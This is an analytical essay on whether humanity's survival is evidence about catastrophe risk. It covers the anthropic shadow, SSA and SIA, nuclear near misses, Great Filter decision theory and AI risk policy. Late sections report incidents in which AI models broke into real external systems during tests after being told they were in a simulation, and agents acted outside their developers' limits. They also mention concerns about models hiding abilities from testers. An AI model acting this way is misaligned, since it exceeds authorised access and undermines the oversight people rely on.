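*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, and life on Earth nearly four billion, which most people would take as a sign that fatal catastrophes are rare. Some writers think we can learn little or nothing from this, because nobody could have found a fatal catastrophe in their own past. The essay *we live in the luckiest timeline* argues that our survival gives us "basically zero insight" into how likely such catastrophes are, because we are alive only in universes where we survived. If so, the decades without a nuclear war and the years without an AI catastrophe don't show that either risk is low.

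### The anthropic shadow

The best-known version of this argument is in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could find in their own history, because no one would have survived them. In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has a 0.5 chance of erupting in a given million years, and humans have a 0.1 chance of surviving an eruption.

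Imagine 200 planets like Earth that each go through one such period. On 100 of them the volcano stays quiet and everyone lives. It erupts on the other 100, and people survive on only ten. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, of which ten have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, the share of survivors with an eruption behind them is

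PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as high as 1 in 11. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that survivors who rely on their own history will underestimate deadly risks, and that the error grows as the event gets deadlier. When nobody can survive an event, the error has no limit, and they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

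Ćirković and colleagues think this argument matters most for hazards that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares. It matters much less for a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can estimate how rare those are from the rest of the galaxy. They also apply it to a common argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983, Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than any collider could produce, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a collision could destroy everything, we would still find the Earth and Moon undamaged, however often that destruction had happened elsewhere.

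### Jack and Jill

Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk, because your beliefs should depend on the evidence you have, and it doesn't matter in itself that you could not have had different evidence.

Eddington's fishing net could catch only long fish, so a catch without small fish seems to be no evidence that the pond has none. But suppose, as Thomas does, that you know someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The wide mesh is now good evidence that there are no small fish, even though you still couldn't have caught one. Similarly, suppose ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet have all reached 100. Their long lives are strong evidence that the diet is healthy if you picked them at random when they were young, but not if you sought them out because they were centenarians.

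To find out which kind of case ours is, Thomas imagines an Earth with one person in each generation. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life has a known chance Q of surviving it. Jack is born after many generations. He finds that eruptions have happened with a certain frequency and that, of course, none ended life. Jill lives at the same time on Mars, where life is in no danger, and studies the same geological record.

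Jill could have discovered it if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. She can treat the eruptions like tosses of a biased coin and conclude that P is close to the observed frequency. If Jack and Jill then tell each other everything they know, the only relevant difference left is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely under one value of P than another, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

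One objection is that Jack, unlike Jill, could be sure without looking that no eruption had been fatal. But he is sure only because he has learned that he lives on Earth and that its people have survived this long. A more serious objection is that fatal eruptions affect how many people ever live, which might change what even Jill should believe. Thomas answers with his principle that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances.

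### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

If the chance of an eruption is known to be 1 in 2, survivors can expect to find eruptions in their history with a frequency of 1 in 11. Jack has the opposite problem, since he knows how often eruptions occurred in his history and wants to work out the chance of one.

Suppose his record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, Q is 0.1, and he is comparing a chance of 1 in 2 with one of 1 in 11.

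| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Among survivors, a history with one eruption in eleven periods is more typical of a dangerous planet than of a safe one. But the calculation must also include the first row, because hardly any life would have lasted eleven periods on the dangerous planet. Thomas compares leaving out the first row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

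The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as Jack would have calculated if eruptions were harmless. Given one eruption, the probability that life survived it is 0.1 whatever the value of P, so that factor appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels. With k eruptions the factor is Qᵏ, which also cancels. Jack can therefore use the historical frequency without adjusting it.

The same reasoning works for events that nobody could survive. If Jack knows that any eruption would have been fatal, he knows that there have been none, and he should think that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but that problem arises with any short record of a rare event, whether or not the observer's survival depends on it. For example, zero would probably also be too low an estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads after 1,000 tails in a row.

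### How often nature could have killed us

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use our survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so that the probability of lasting t years is

exp(−μt)

If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so this limit is less certain. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the less certain limit to 1 in 870,000.

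They then checked whether the anthropic shadow undermines these figures. If a species needs a long time to develop science, all scientists will find that their species has a long past, however dangerous the world is. In the paper's models, this effect usually makes little difference, because where species tend to die out within 1,000 years, the few that develop science do so unusually fast and have only a short past. If science depends on a single lucky step, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises by a factor of at most 1.2.

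In these models, the limits fail only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that they didn't need to correct for the shadow even in that extreme case. Their adjusted calculation takes it for granted that humans at some point became able to do science, and asks what we learn in addition from having reached our present age. But lasting long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The probability of all the evidence together is

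P(humans have developed science by now, given that they have survived) × exp(−μt)

For natural hazards, the first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels and the original limits are unchanged. Thomas therefore agrees with their numbers and gives a stronger reason for trusting them.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They thought Earth's survival alone could not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years. One possible cause was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If such events were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form planets as late as Earth, and most observers would live on planets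 that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that a typical region is sterilized at most about once per billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the date of Earth's formation is informative only about disasters that would have prevented Earth from forming, as vacuum decay would. Tegmark and Bostrom also listed the danger of a race of hostile robots spreading through space, which would be more likely to seize existing planets than to wait for new ones to form.

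Thomas makes the simpler complaint that Tegmark and Bostrom left out their best evidence, which is that nothing has destroyed our part of the universe in 13.7 billion years. Including it raises the shortest average interval between disasters that the evidence allows (at 95% confidence) from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion. Their attempt to correct for the shadow had made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence warranted.

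### Whether SSA brings the shadow back

A reader who prefers SSA doesn't need to rely on Thomas's principle about chances, as Taylor (2023) shows in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. In a slightly simplified version of her example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and you begin by thinking the two equally likely. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find that you live after it.

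Under SSA, you first consider how likely each kind of world is. The probability that the world was dangerous and survived is 0.5% (half of 1%), and the probability that it was safer and survived is 45% (half of 90%). In both cases, half of all people live after the war, so the fact that you live after it doesn't favor either. The odds are therefore 90:1 that the danger was low, and the probability that it was high falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

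SIA gives the same answer, because both worlds you could still be in have two billion people. Before you know when you live, SIA assigns a dangerous Cold War a somewhat lower probability than SSA does, because extinction would have left fewer people you could be. Once you know that you live after the Cold War, the two rules agree. Taylor points out that they can disagree only if the worlds that still fit your evidence have different populations. The doomsday argument applies in that case, and it concerns what happens next rather than the danger already survived.

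### The best remaining defense

Someone could still defend the anthropic shadow by saying that our own existence is never evidence, since we could not have observed anything else. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this idea with Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If you pull the trigger, survive and learn nothing from it, you should be equally happy to use either gun for a second round. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about one chance in 1,000. Anyone watching would bet on the player who keeps the same gun, and it is hard to see why the players themselves should reason differently.

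A better defense is that if the universe contains a huge number of inhabited planets, it is practically certain that somebody will reach our stage, even if the danger is extreme. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes the related point that a selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why there are any observers at all. With enough planets, the existence of observers needs no special explanation.

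Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow argument works only if there are many planets and you adopt SSA with a reference class made up only of observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. You are then certain to find yourself on a planet that has lasted this long, so the first row of the table no longer counts. Only the second row is left, and it favors the higher chance of an eruption by about 4 to 1, so the anthropic shadow is real.

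There is little reason to choose this reference class. Nobody has explained what "the same point" would mean for creatures on another planet. It could be the time since their planet formed, since life began there or since they learned to speak. If the class also includes people who lived earlier, then living late is once again evidence that planets tend to last, and the reasoning becomes a version of the doomsday argument.

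That remainder can be small. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden considers two planets that may each last one or two periods. The risk of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. An observer who lives in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 36% under SIA and 39% under SSA. Both are well below the initial 50%, so survival is reassuring under either rule. The economist Philip Trammell replied that the gap between the two figures comes from the doomsday argument, not a separate effect, and Finnveden largely agreed.

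Even with the narrow reference class, our survival can be evidence that our risk is low. Suppose that half of all planets face a 99% chance of extinction at our stage and the other half a 10% chance. For every survivor on a dangerous planet, there will be 90 on safer planets, so a random survivor is probably on a safer one. The shadow can therefore hide a risk that is equally severe everywhere, but not one that varies from planet to planet. The risk from weapons or AI presumably does vary, because it depends partly on how carefully a civilization handles them.

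This defense depends on a reference class that hardly anyone has argued for. An analyst could give the defense a little weight, but it is a weak basis for multiplying a risk estimate by 5.5.

### Nuclear near misses

The Cold War, which had many accidents and alarms, is the usual example of a danger that survivors might underestimate. The journal article *Introduction: Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* counts 32 "Broken Arrows", the Pentagon's term for its worst accidents with nuclear weapons. It also describes Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war too realistically. A fact sheet on close calls from NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, describes how a dropped wrench fell 70 feet inside a missile silo and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded and threw its warhead into a ditch 200 yards away, but the warhead did not detonate.

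Even if the shadow exists, it has little effect in the case of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the factor of 5.5 in the volcano example would shrink to 1.0005. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's related point that if nuclear wars were frequent and people usually rebuilt afterward, most observers would find such a war in their past. We don't, which is evidence that nuclear wars are not so frequent.

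So we can treat the absence of nuclear war as ordinary evidence and ask how strong it is. In *datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight argues that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower our estimate of the annual risk. The chance of getting through 62 years would be about 4% if the annual risk were 5%, 54% if it were 1%, and 94% if it were 0.1%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as 5%, but it hardly helps us choose between 1% and 0.1%, a difference that matters a great deal over a century or two.

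Near misses help to fill the gap because, like Jack's eruptions, they can be counted, and we know that none led to a war. Suppose there were ten serious ones in those 62 years. If each had a 50% chance of starting a war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about one in 1,000. If each had a 5% chance, it would have been about 60%. The record therefore suggests that the average near miss had less than a 50% chance of starting a war. But ten near misses with a 5% chance each still amount to an annual risk of about 0.8%, so a long list of them is a bad sign even though none led to war.

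Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to compare human-made dangers with natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their upper limit of 1 in 14,000 for all natural causes combined.

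### A few years without an AI catastrophe

The limits on extinction risk inferred from humanity's survival do not apply to AI, because they cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years without facing advanced AI, so the relevant record is only a few years long.

We don't need to correct the record of years without an AI catastrophe for the anthropic shadow. A permanent loss of control to AI could leave billions of people alive to notice it, and Thomas's argument applies to extinction caused by AI as it does to volcanoes. The years without a catastrophe are therefore evidence that the risk is low, though there haven't been many of them.

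Laplace's rule of succession shows how little they can establish. Suppose you begin by thinking that every possible annual risk, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After n years without a catastrophe, the probability of one in the next year is

1/(n + 2)

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance, or 17%, of a catastrophe in the next year. After ten safe years it would give 8%, and after 200,000 about 1 in 200,000. The 17% is not a good forecast, because we know more about AI than that it hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. But someone who knew nothing else would still be very worried after four safe years.

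The same years do little to settle a disagreement between better-informed people. If you think the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, four safe years lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 41%. If you think 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, they lower it only to 49%. Most of your estimate has to come from other sources, such as direct assessments of the systems.

Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident, then announces that it is perfectly safe. The juggler's survival is some evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons to expect danger. AI developers' record is even weaker evidence than the juggler's, because their systems keep becoming more capable. A year in which no system could cause a catastrophe would have been safe whether or not the developers' precautions worked, so it has a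 likelihood ratio of 1. If only the most recent year's systems were capable enough, only one of the four years counts, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a catastrophe in the next year. If next year's systems will be the first capable enough, none of the past years are evidence that the precautions work.

Incidents short of catastrophe are more informative, because there are more of them. Several laboratories disclosed such incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. By mid-October OpenAI had published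 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These incidents are direct evidence that AI systems sometimes act outside the limits their developers intended and that safeguards sometimes fail to stop them.

An analyst can treat these incidents much like nuclear close calls, by estimating how often they happen and how likely each one is to become a disaster. The second number is much harder to estimate. If each incident had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 36% chance that the first twenty incidents caused none. These incidents also involve today's systems, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about how similar failures would end in more capable systems.

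The count is also subject to an ordinary selection effect, because laboratories can report only the incidents they detect and often choose which of those to publish. A rising total might mean that systems are behaving worse, that more people are using them or that monitoring has improved, so an analyst needs to know how much the systems were used and how closely they were monitored.

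## What a changed probability means for a choice

Suppose an analyst concludes from all this evidence that civilizations at our stage probably tend to fail. Hanson and Bostrom, two of the people who did most to develop the Great Filter argument, drew nearly opposite lessons from that possibility. Hanson wrote that the larger the remaining filter, the more carefully humanity should try to avoid disasters. He suggested protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth, taking special care over physics experiments that might destroy the world, and giving higher priority to projects, like the sealed habitat Biosphere 2, that might let some people survive a catastrophe. After reading Grace's argument, he added in *Very Bad News* that he was now far more eager to improve refuges. Bostrom concluded that a late filter would leave humanity no hope of settling the galaxy, since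 we have no reason to expect better luck than other species.

Hanson and Bostrom could agree on every probability and still react this differently. A precaution is worth taking if it improves the chance of a good outcome enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and that improvement can grow or shrink as the danger increases.

### When more danger makes a precaution worth less

Suppose a civilization faces many independent dangers, and some precaution would prevent one in ten of the resulting disasters. The precaution would raise the civilization's chance of survival from s to s^0.9.

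| Chance of survival without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 0.95 |
| 35% | 39% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.015 |

Someone whose estimate falls from 90% to 35% should take Hanson's advice, because the same precaution now does four times as much good. But if the estimate falls to one in 10,000, the precaution achieves almost nothing, and Bostrom's pessimism makes more sense.

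*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes another way danger can discourage prevention. It separates the risk m that a person dies in a given period from the risk M that humanity dies out. A selfish person multiplies the value of anything t periods away by (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who values their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, multiplies by (1 − M)ᵗ alone, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. A higher M therefore makes everyone in the model less patient. For the person who values their descendants, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if M is 0.1% a year, but only 36% if M is 2%. Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why people spend so little on preventing catastrophes, including those that AI might cause.

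Their result depends on the danger continuing indefinitely. At a constant annual risk of r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r years, so halving a 2% risk adds 50 years and halving a 0.2% risk adds 500. If humanity instead faces the danger from AI only once, halving the larger risk helps more. Halving a 50% risk raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, while halving a 5% risk raises it by only 2.5.

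### One policy for everyone in the same position

These calculations all start from a probability, and SSA and SIA can give values for it that differ by many orders of magnitude. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to make the choice without deciding between them. In his theory, you use the chances that an outsider would give, such as 1/2 for a fair coin. You then choose the policy that would have the best results if everyone whose decision is bound to match yours also followed it.

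In Armstrong's version of Sleeping Beauty, she can buy a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to pay £x, she loses x on heads. On tails she gains 1 − x twice, because she wakes up twice. If she adds up the money, the expected result is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay anything up to £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the expected result is ½ − x, and she should pay no more than £1/2. The first price is what you would expect from someone who accepts SIA and the second from someone who accepts SSA, yet in both calculations the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. The prices differ only because Beauty wants different things.

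Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose the experimenter creates one of two identical women if the coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails. A woman who cares only about her own body ignores the case where the coin lands heads and the other woman is created instead, so she will pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whichever woman has her memories and character, she counts the loss in that case as her own and will pay at most £1/2.

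Armstrong's main reason for accepting the theory is consistency over time. On Sunday, Beauty can see which policy she wants her later selves to follow, and she would commit them to it if she could. Critics who consider only an action's effects will object that Monday's decision has no effect on Tuesday's. Armstrong answers that the two decisions can be connected by a self-confirming link. This is a belief about how two people's decisions are connected that comes true if both people hold it. Identical people who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason in the same way from that belief and choose alike, so the belief is false.

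Armstrong also applies the theory to the doomsday argument. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and a thousand times as many people will ever live if it survives than if it doesn't. You can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. If you want to raise average welfare, the second is worth about 500 times as much, because £1 raises the average far more if fewer people ever live. You would choose the second coupon while still giving humanity a 50% chance, though someone watching might think you expected doom. Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

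That seems right about the bet, though a person who wants to know whether humanity will survive may feel that Armstrong has answered a different question. Applying the theory to the Great Filter also requires other decision-makers whose choices match ours. A large enough universe would contain exact copies of us, but most civilizations at our stage would have different bodies, politics and laboratories. Armstrong makes a weaker claim about people who are not identical, which is that they can gain by cooperating in this way only if they have an agreed way to divide the gains.

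### How the stakes can cancel the shift

Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) had already applied similar reasoning to the filter. In Dai's thought experiment, a perfect predictor came to the solar system a million years ago, hid a device that could destroy the Earth, and tossed a coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it predicted whether you would one day press a certain button. If you would, the device goes off just after you press it. If you wouldn't, it went off a million years ago. Dai would press the button, because the chance of destruction is the same either way and pressing it at least gives humanity a history. By the same reasoning, a late filter is no worse than an equally severe early one.

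One commenter replied that we already know we got through the early steps, and that he wants information that will help him and his descendants from here on. For them, a late filter is plainly bad news. Dai compares whole universes, which matters if you are choosing a policy for everyone in your position.

Dai accepted that such a policy could include spending heavily on late filters, since more copies of us live in universes that have them. Another commenter pointed out that copies in early-filter universes can eventually affect a larger share of the universe's resources. In 2019 Lukas Finnveden developed this into an argument that the two effects roughly cancel.

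Suppose an early filter and a late one are equally likely before you consider your own existence. With the late filter, a region of space contains 100 times as many civilizations like ours, but each can expect to reach only a hundredth as much of it.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations in our position | 1 | 100 |
| Share of the region that each can expect to reach | 50% | 0.5% |
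| Total gain if a shared policy raises each one's share by a tenth | 5% of the region | 5% of the region |

Someone who accepts SIA is now 99% sure of the late filter. But the shared choice affects the same amount of space in either case, so when choosing a policy they should give the two possibilities equal weight, as they did at the start. SIA divides the probability of each value of q by q, and the amount of space a civilization can expect to reach is proportional to q, so multiplying the two gives back the original probability.

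This cancellation depends on what you value. It holds only if the total good is the sum of the good in each civilization, twice as much space is twice as good, and almost everything that matters lies in the distant future. The policy must also have the same proportional effect in both universes. A precaution that adds one percentage point to every civilization's chance of expanding, if one exists, would do far more good in the universe with 100 civilizations.

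The cancellation doesn't occur for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. If each civilization has eight billion members, a policy that saves them all saves eight billion people in the first universe and 800 billion in the second. No other factor is 100 times smaller to offset this difference, so the late filter gets 100 times the weight, as it does under SIA.

The same is true of a person who accepts SIA and cares only about the eight billion people on Earth. If their probability of a deadly catastrophe rises from 10% to 20%, the expected number of deaths doubles from 0.8 billion to 1.6 billion, whatever share of the galaxy humanity might have reached. For them the probability counts in full, but only the probability of filters that kill. If most civilizations survive comfortably at home, a low q takes nothing from anyone now alive. (Someone this partial who follows anthropic decision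 theory instead of SIA may return to even odds, depending on which kind of selfishness they have.)

So two people can accept the same argument about the filter and disagree about how much more cautious to be. Someone who cares mainly about the future of the galaxy may have less reason to become more cautious than someone who mainly wants their children to live.

### If the usual precautions failed

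*Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) begins with a story that the philosophers Gibbard and Harper used in decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Shulman thinks a late filter would leave us in a similar position. If nearly every civilization has failed, our adopting a precaution is strong evidence that it doesn't work, because many civilizations like ours must have adopted it too. Knowing about the Great Filter wouldn't save us either, since many of them presumably knew about it.

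*The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) concludes from this that we should expect less from the strategies that other civilizations are most likely to have tried, which are those that cost little, have few side effects and look likely to work. It also advises looking harder at strategies that others would have missed.

A simple inequality shows how far this goes. Let f be the share of civilizations that use a precaution, and w the share of those users that go on to expand. The users who expand are only some of all those that do, so f × w can't be greater than q, and

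w ≤ q/f

If q is one in a million, the limits are:

| Share of civilizations that use the precaution | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Half | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million or fewer | No limit |

Refuges are a good example. A commenter on Dai's essay objected to Hanson's interest in them, arguing that if refuges worked, some civilization would have used them and then colonized the universe. Adding a few more refuges would be a poor response to a filter this severe.

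The third row is not a recommendation. Most precautions that hardly anyone tries are useless, and their rarity means only that the silence isn't evidence against them. The inequality also assumes that we know q is tiny. Suppose a standard precaution adds five percentage points to our chance of survival if the filter is behind us and nothing if a severe one is ahead, while an odd precaution adds one point in either case. If you give the severe late filter a 10% probability, the standard precaution adds an average of 4.5 points and the odd one adds 1. The odd one is better only if you are more than 80% sure that the severe filter lies ahead.

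Even someone who is that sure has two further reasons for doubt. First, other civilizations may have stayed home by choice, or because nobody can cross interstellar space, in which case their precautions may have worked. Second, they may have taken the right precautions but put too little effort into them. If civilizations generally become less patient as danger rises, as people do in Growiec and Prettner's model, then most would underinvest, and a very large effort would be unusual. So the argument counts against a small increase in ordinary precautions, but much less against a hundredfold increase.

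Miller and Felton look for strategies that older civilizations could not have used. In passages that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, they propose studying facts about the universe that nobody could have discovered a billion years ago. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, might be one such fact if it was undetectable then. They also suggest looking for planets that physics experiments have destroyed. This search seems more useful because it might identify a specific danger, while it is hard to see how a discovery about dark energy would help anyone control an AI system.

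This advice is also in tension with the idea of a shared policy. If we choose an unusual precaution because of Miller and Felton's argument, everyone in our position who follows the same argument will choose it too, so it won't be unusual. Shulman allows for an exception when some bizarre fluke makes a strategy possible for us and almost nobody else.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose to escape by tossing coins to make some of our decisions. If about 100 civilizations have failed before us, we could settle seven yes-or-no questions at random, such as whether to develop a certain technology. Seven tosses have 128 possible results, so different civilizations would take different paths, and ours would have roughly a 1% chance of finding one that works. They recognize that if every civilization behaved this recklessly, the recklessness itself could kill them, so they suggest first tossing another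 coin to decide whether to randomize at all.

Gambling on a 1% chance of survival makes sense only if we would otherwise be nearly certain to fail. Suppose direct study of the risks gives us an 85% chance of survival if no severe filter lies ahead, and no chance if one does. We would then have to be about 99% sure of the severe filter before the gamble improved our odds. Without SIA, no evidence about the sky comes close to justifying that much confidence, and even with SIA the filter might be harmless.

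### Delay or speed

Turchin and Yampolskiy mention two mistakes that every civilization might be making. One is to build AI that kills everyone and later shuts itself down. The other is to refuse to build AI when only AI could have managed the dangers of synthetic biology. Someone who learned that a late filter exists, but not what causes it, could therefore argue either for delaying AI or for hurrying it.

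Suppose humanity can build advanced AI now or wait ten years, and waiting would halve the risk from AI because researchers would learn to make it safer. Another danger threatens humanity every year until a safe AI ends it. At first you estimate the risk from AI at 10% if we build it now, and the risk from the other danger at 0.2% a year. You then learn that civilizations fail more often than you thought, and multiply one or both risks by five.

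| | AI risk if built now | Other risk per year | Survival if we build now | Survival if we wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10% | 0.2% | 90% | 93% |
| AI is the cause | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 74% |
| The other danger is the cause | 10% | 1% | 90% | 86% |
| Both are | 50% | 1% | 50% | 68% |

In the third row, for example, humanity has a 90.4% chance of getting through ten years at a 1% annual risk, then a 95% chance of surviving the safer AI, for a combined chance of 86%. The news makes waiting a better idea if AI is the cause and a worse one if something else is.

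If you know only that exactly one of the two risks has risen, you have to average the second and third rows. Waiting gains about 24 percentage points in the second row and loses 4 in the third, so it is the better choice if there is more than about a 15% chance that AI is the cause. This assumes that ten years of work would halve the danger from AI. If the work would reduce it by only a tenth, waiting gains 4 points in the second row and loses 8 in the third, so the chance that AI is the cause has to be above about 66% for waiting to be better. If the work would make AI no safer, waiting is the worse choice in every row, even when AI is the greatest danger.

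The choice also depends on how much AI would reduce the other danger. If AI could do nothing about it, humanity would face that danger with or without a delay, and any delay that made AI safer would be worthwhile. The case for speed requires a large danger that AI would remove. Biologists and military analysts are the people to estimate the size of that danger, and an empty sky doesn't help them do it.

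Miller and Felton think the silence should make us "at least slightly more willing" to try building a self-improving AI. Such an attempt might go wrong in a way that would be visible across the universe. Since we see no runaway AI, they infer that few civilizations have tried this, so it may be one of the rare strategies that could still work.

The inference is weak. Many civilizations may have tried the strategy and been ruined by an AI that never left home, the third of the four outcomes considered earlier, which leaves the sky just as empty. Others may have died before they could try. Even if the strategy is rare, the risk that makes it attractive in this argument is an AI that destroys its makers and then everything else in its path. Only someone already close to certain of failing by other means should find the strategy tempting.

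Delay also carries a danger that the two-risk example leaves out. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson divides possible late filters into those caused by too little coordination and those caused by too much. A war or a reckless race is the first kind. In the second kind, a world government prevents expansion for as long as life survives, perhaps because it fears that distant colonies would escape its control and outgrow it. Hanson thinks neither kind is very likely, worries about both roughly equally, and says he doesn't know whether more or less world government would be safer.

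A worldwide delay in AI development would need some of the coordination that Hanson worries about, so it matters how governments would enforce the delay and how it would end. A ten-year agreement that lapses unless its members renew it carries much less of this danger than a permanent authority that can forbid a technology everywhere. For people now alive, though, a permanent ban that kept them safe might be acceptable, even if it meant nobody from Earth ever reached another star.

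## How much weight laboratories and governments should give it

In November 2026 the company Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Both reasons concern Anthropic's own systems and don't depend on what happened to any other civilization.

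A decision like this depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of harm they will accept in return for the benefits of going ahead. Developers and governments rarely state theirs as a number, so we have to infer it from their rules and the reasons they give.

### How developers and states limit the risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for what its models can do, including how far they can automate AI research and whether they can help develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company thinks the danger from its current models is acceptable. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely.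 All eight claims are about the models, the safeguards or the ways harm could occur, and none is about the silent sky or humanity's birth rank.

Anthropic states its conclusion in words. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can see the increase, but not how much further the rating would have to rise before Anthropic stopped.

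The policy has also become less binding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a very loose statement of risk tolerance.

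In September, Amodei had already argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that risk prevention needed time to keep up. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved.

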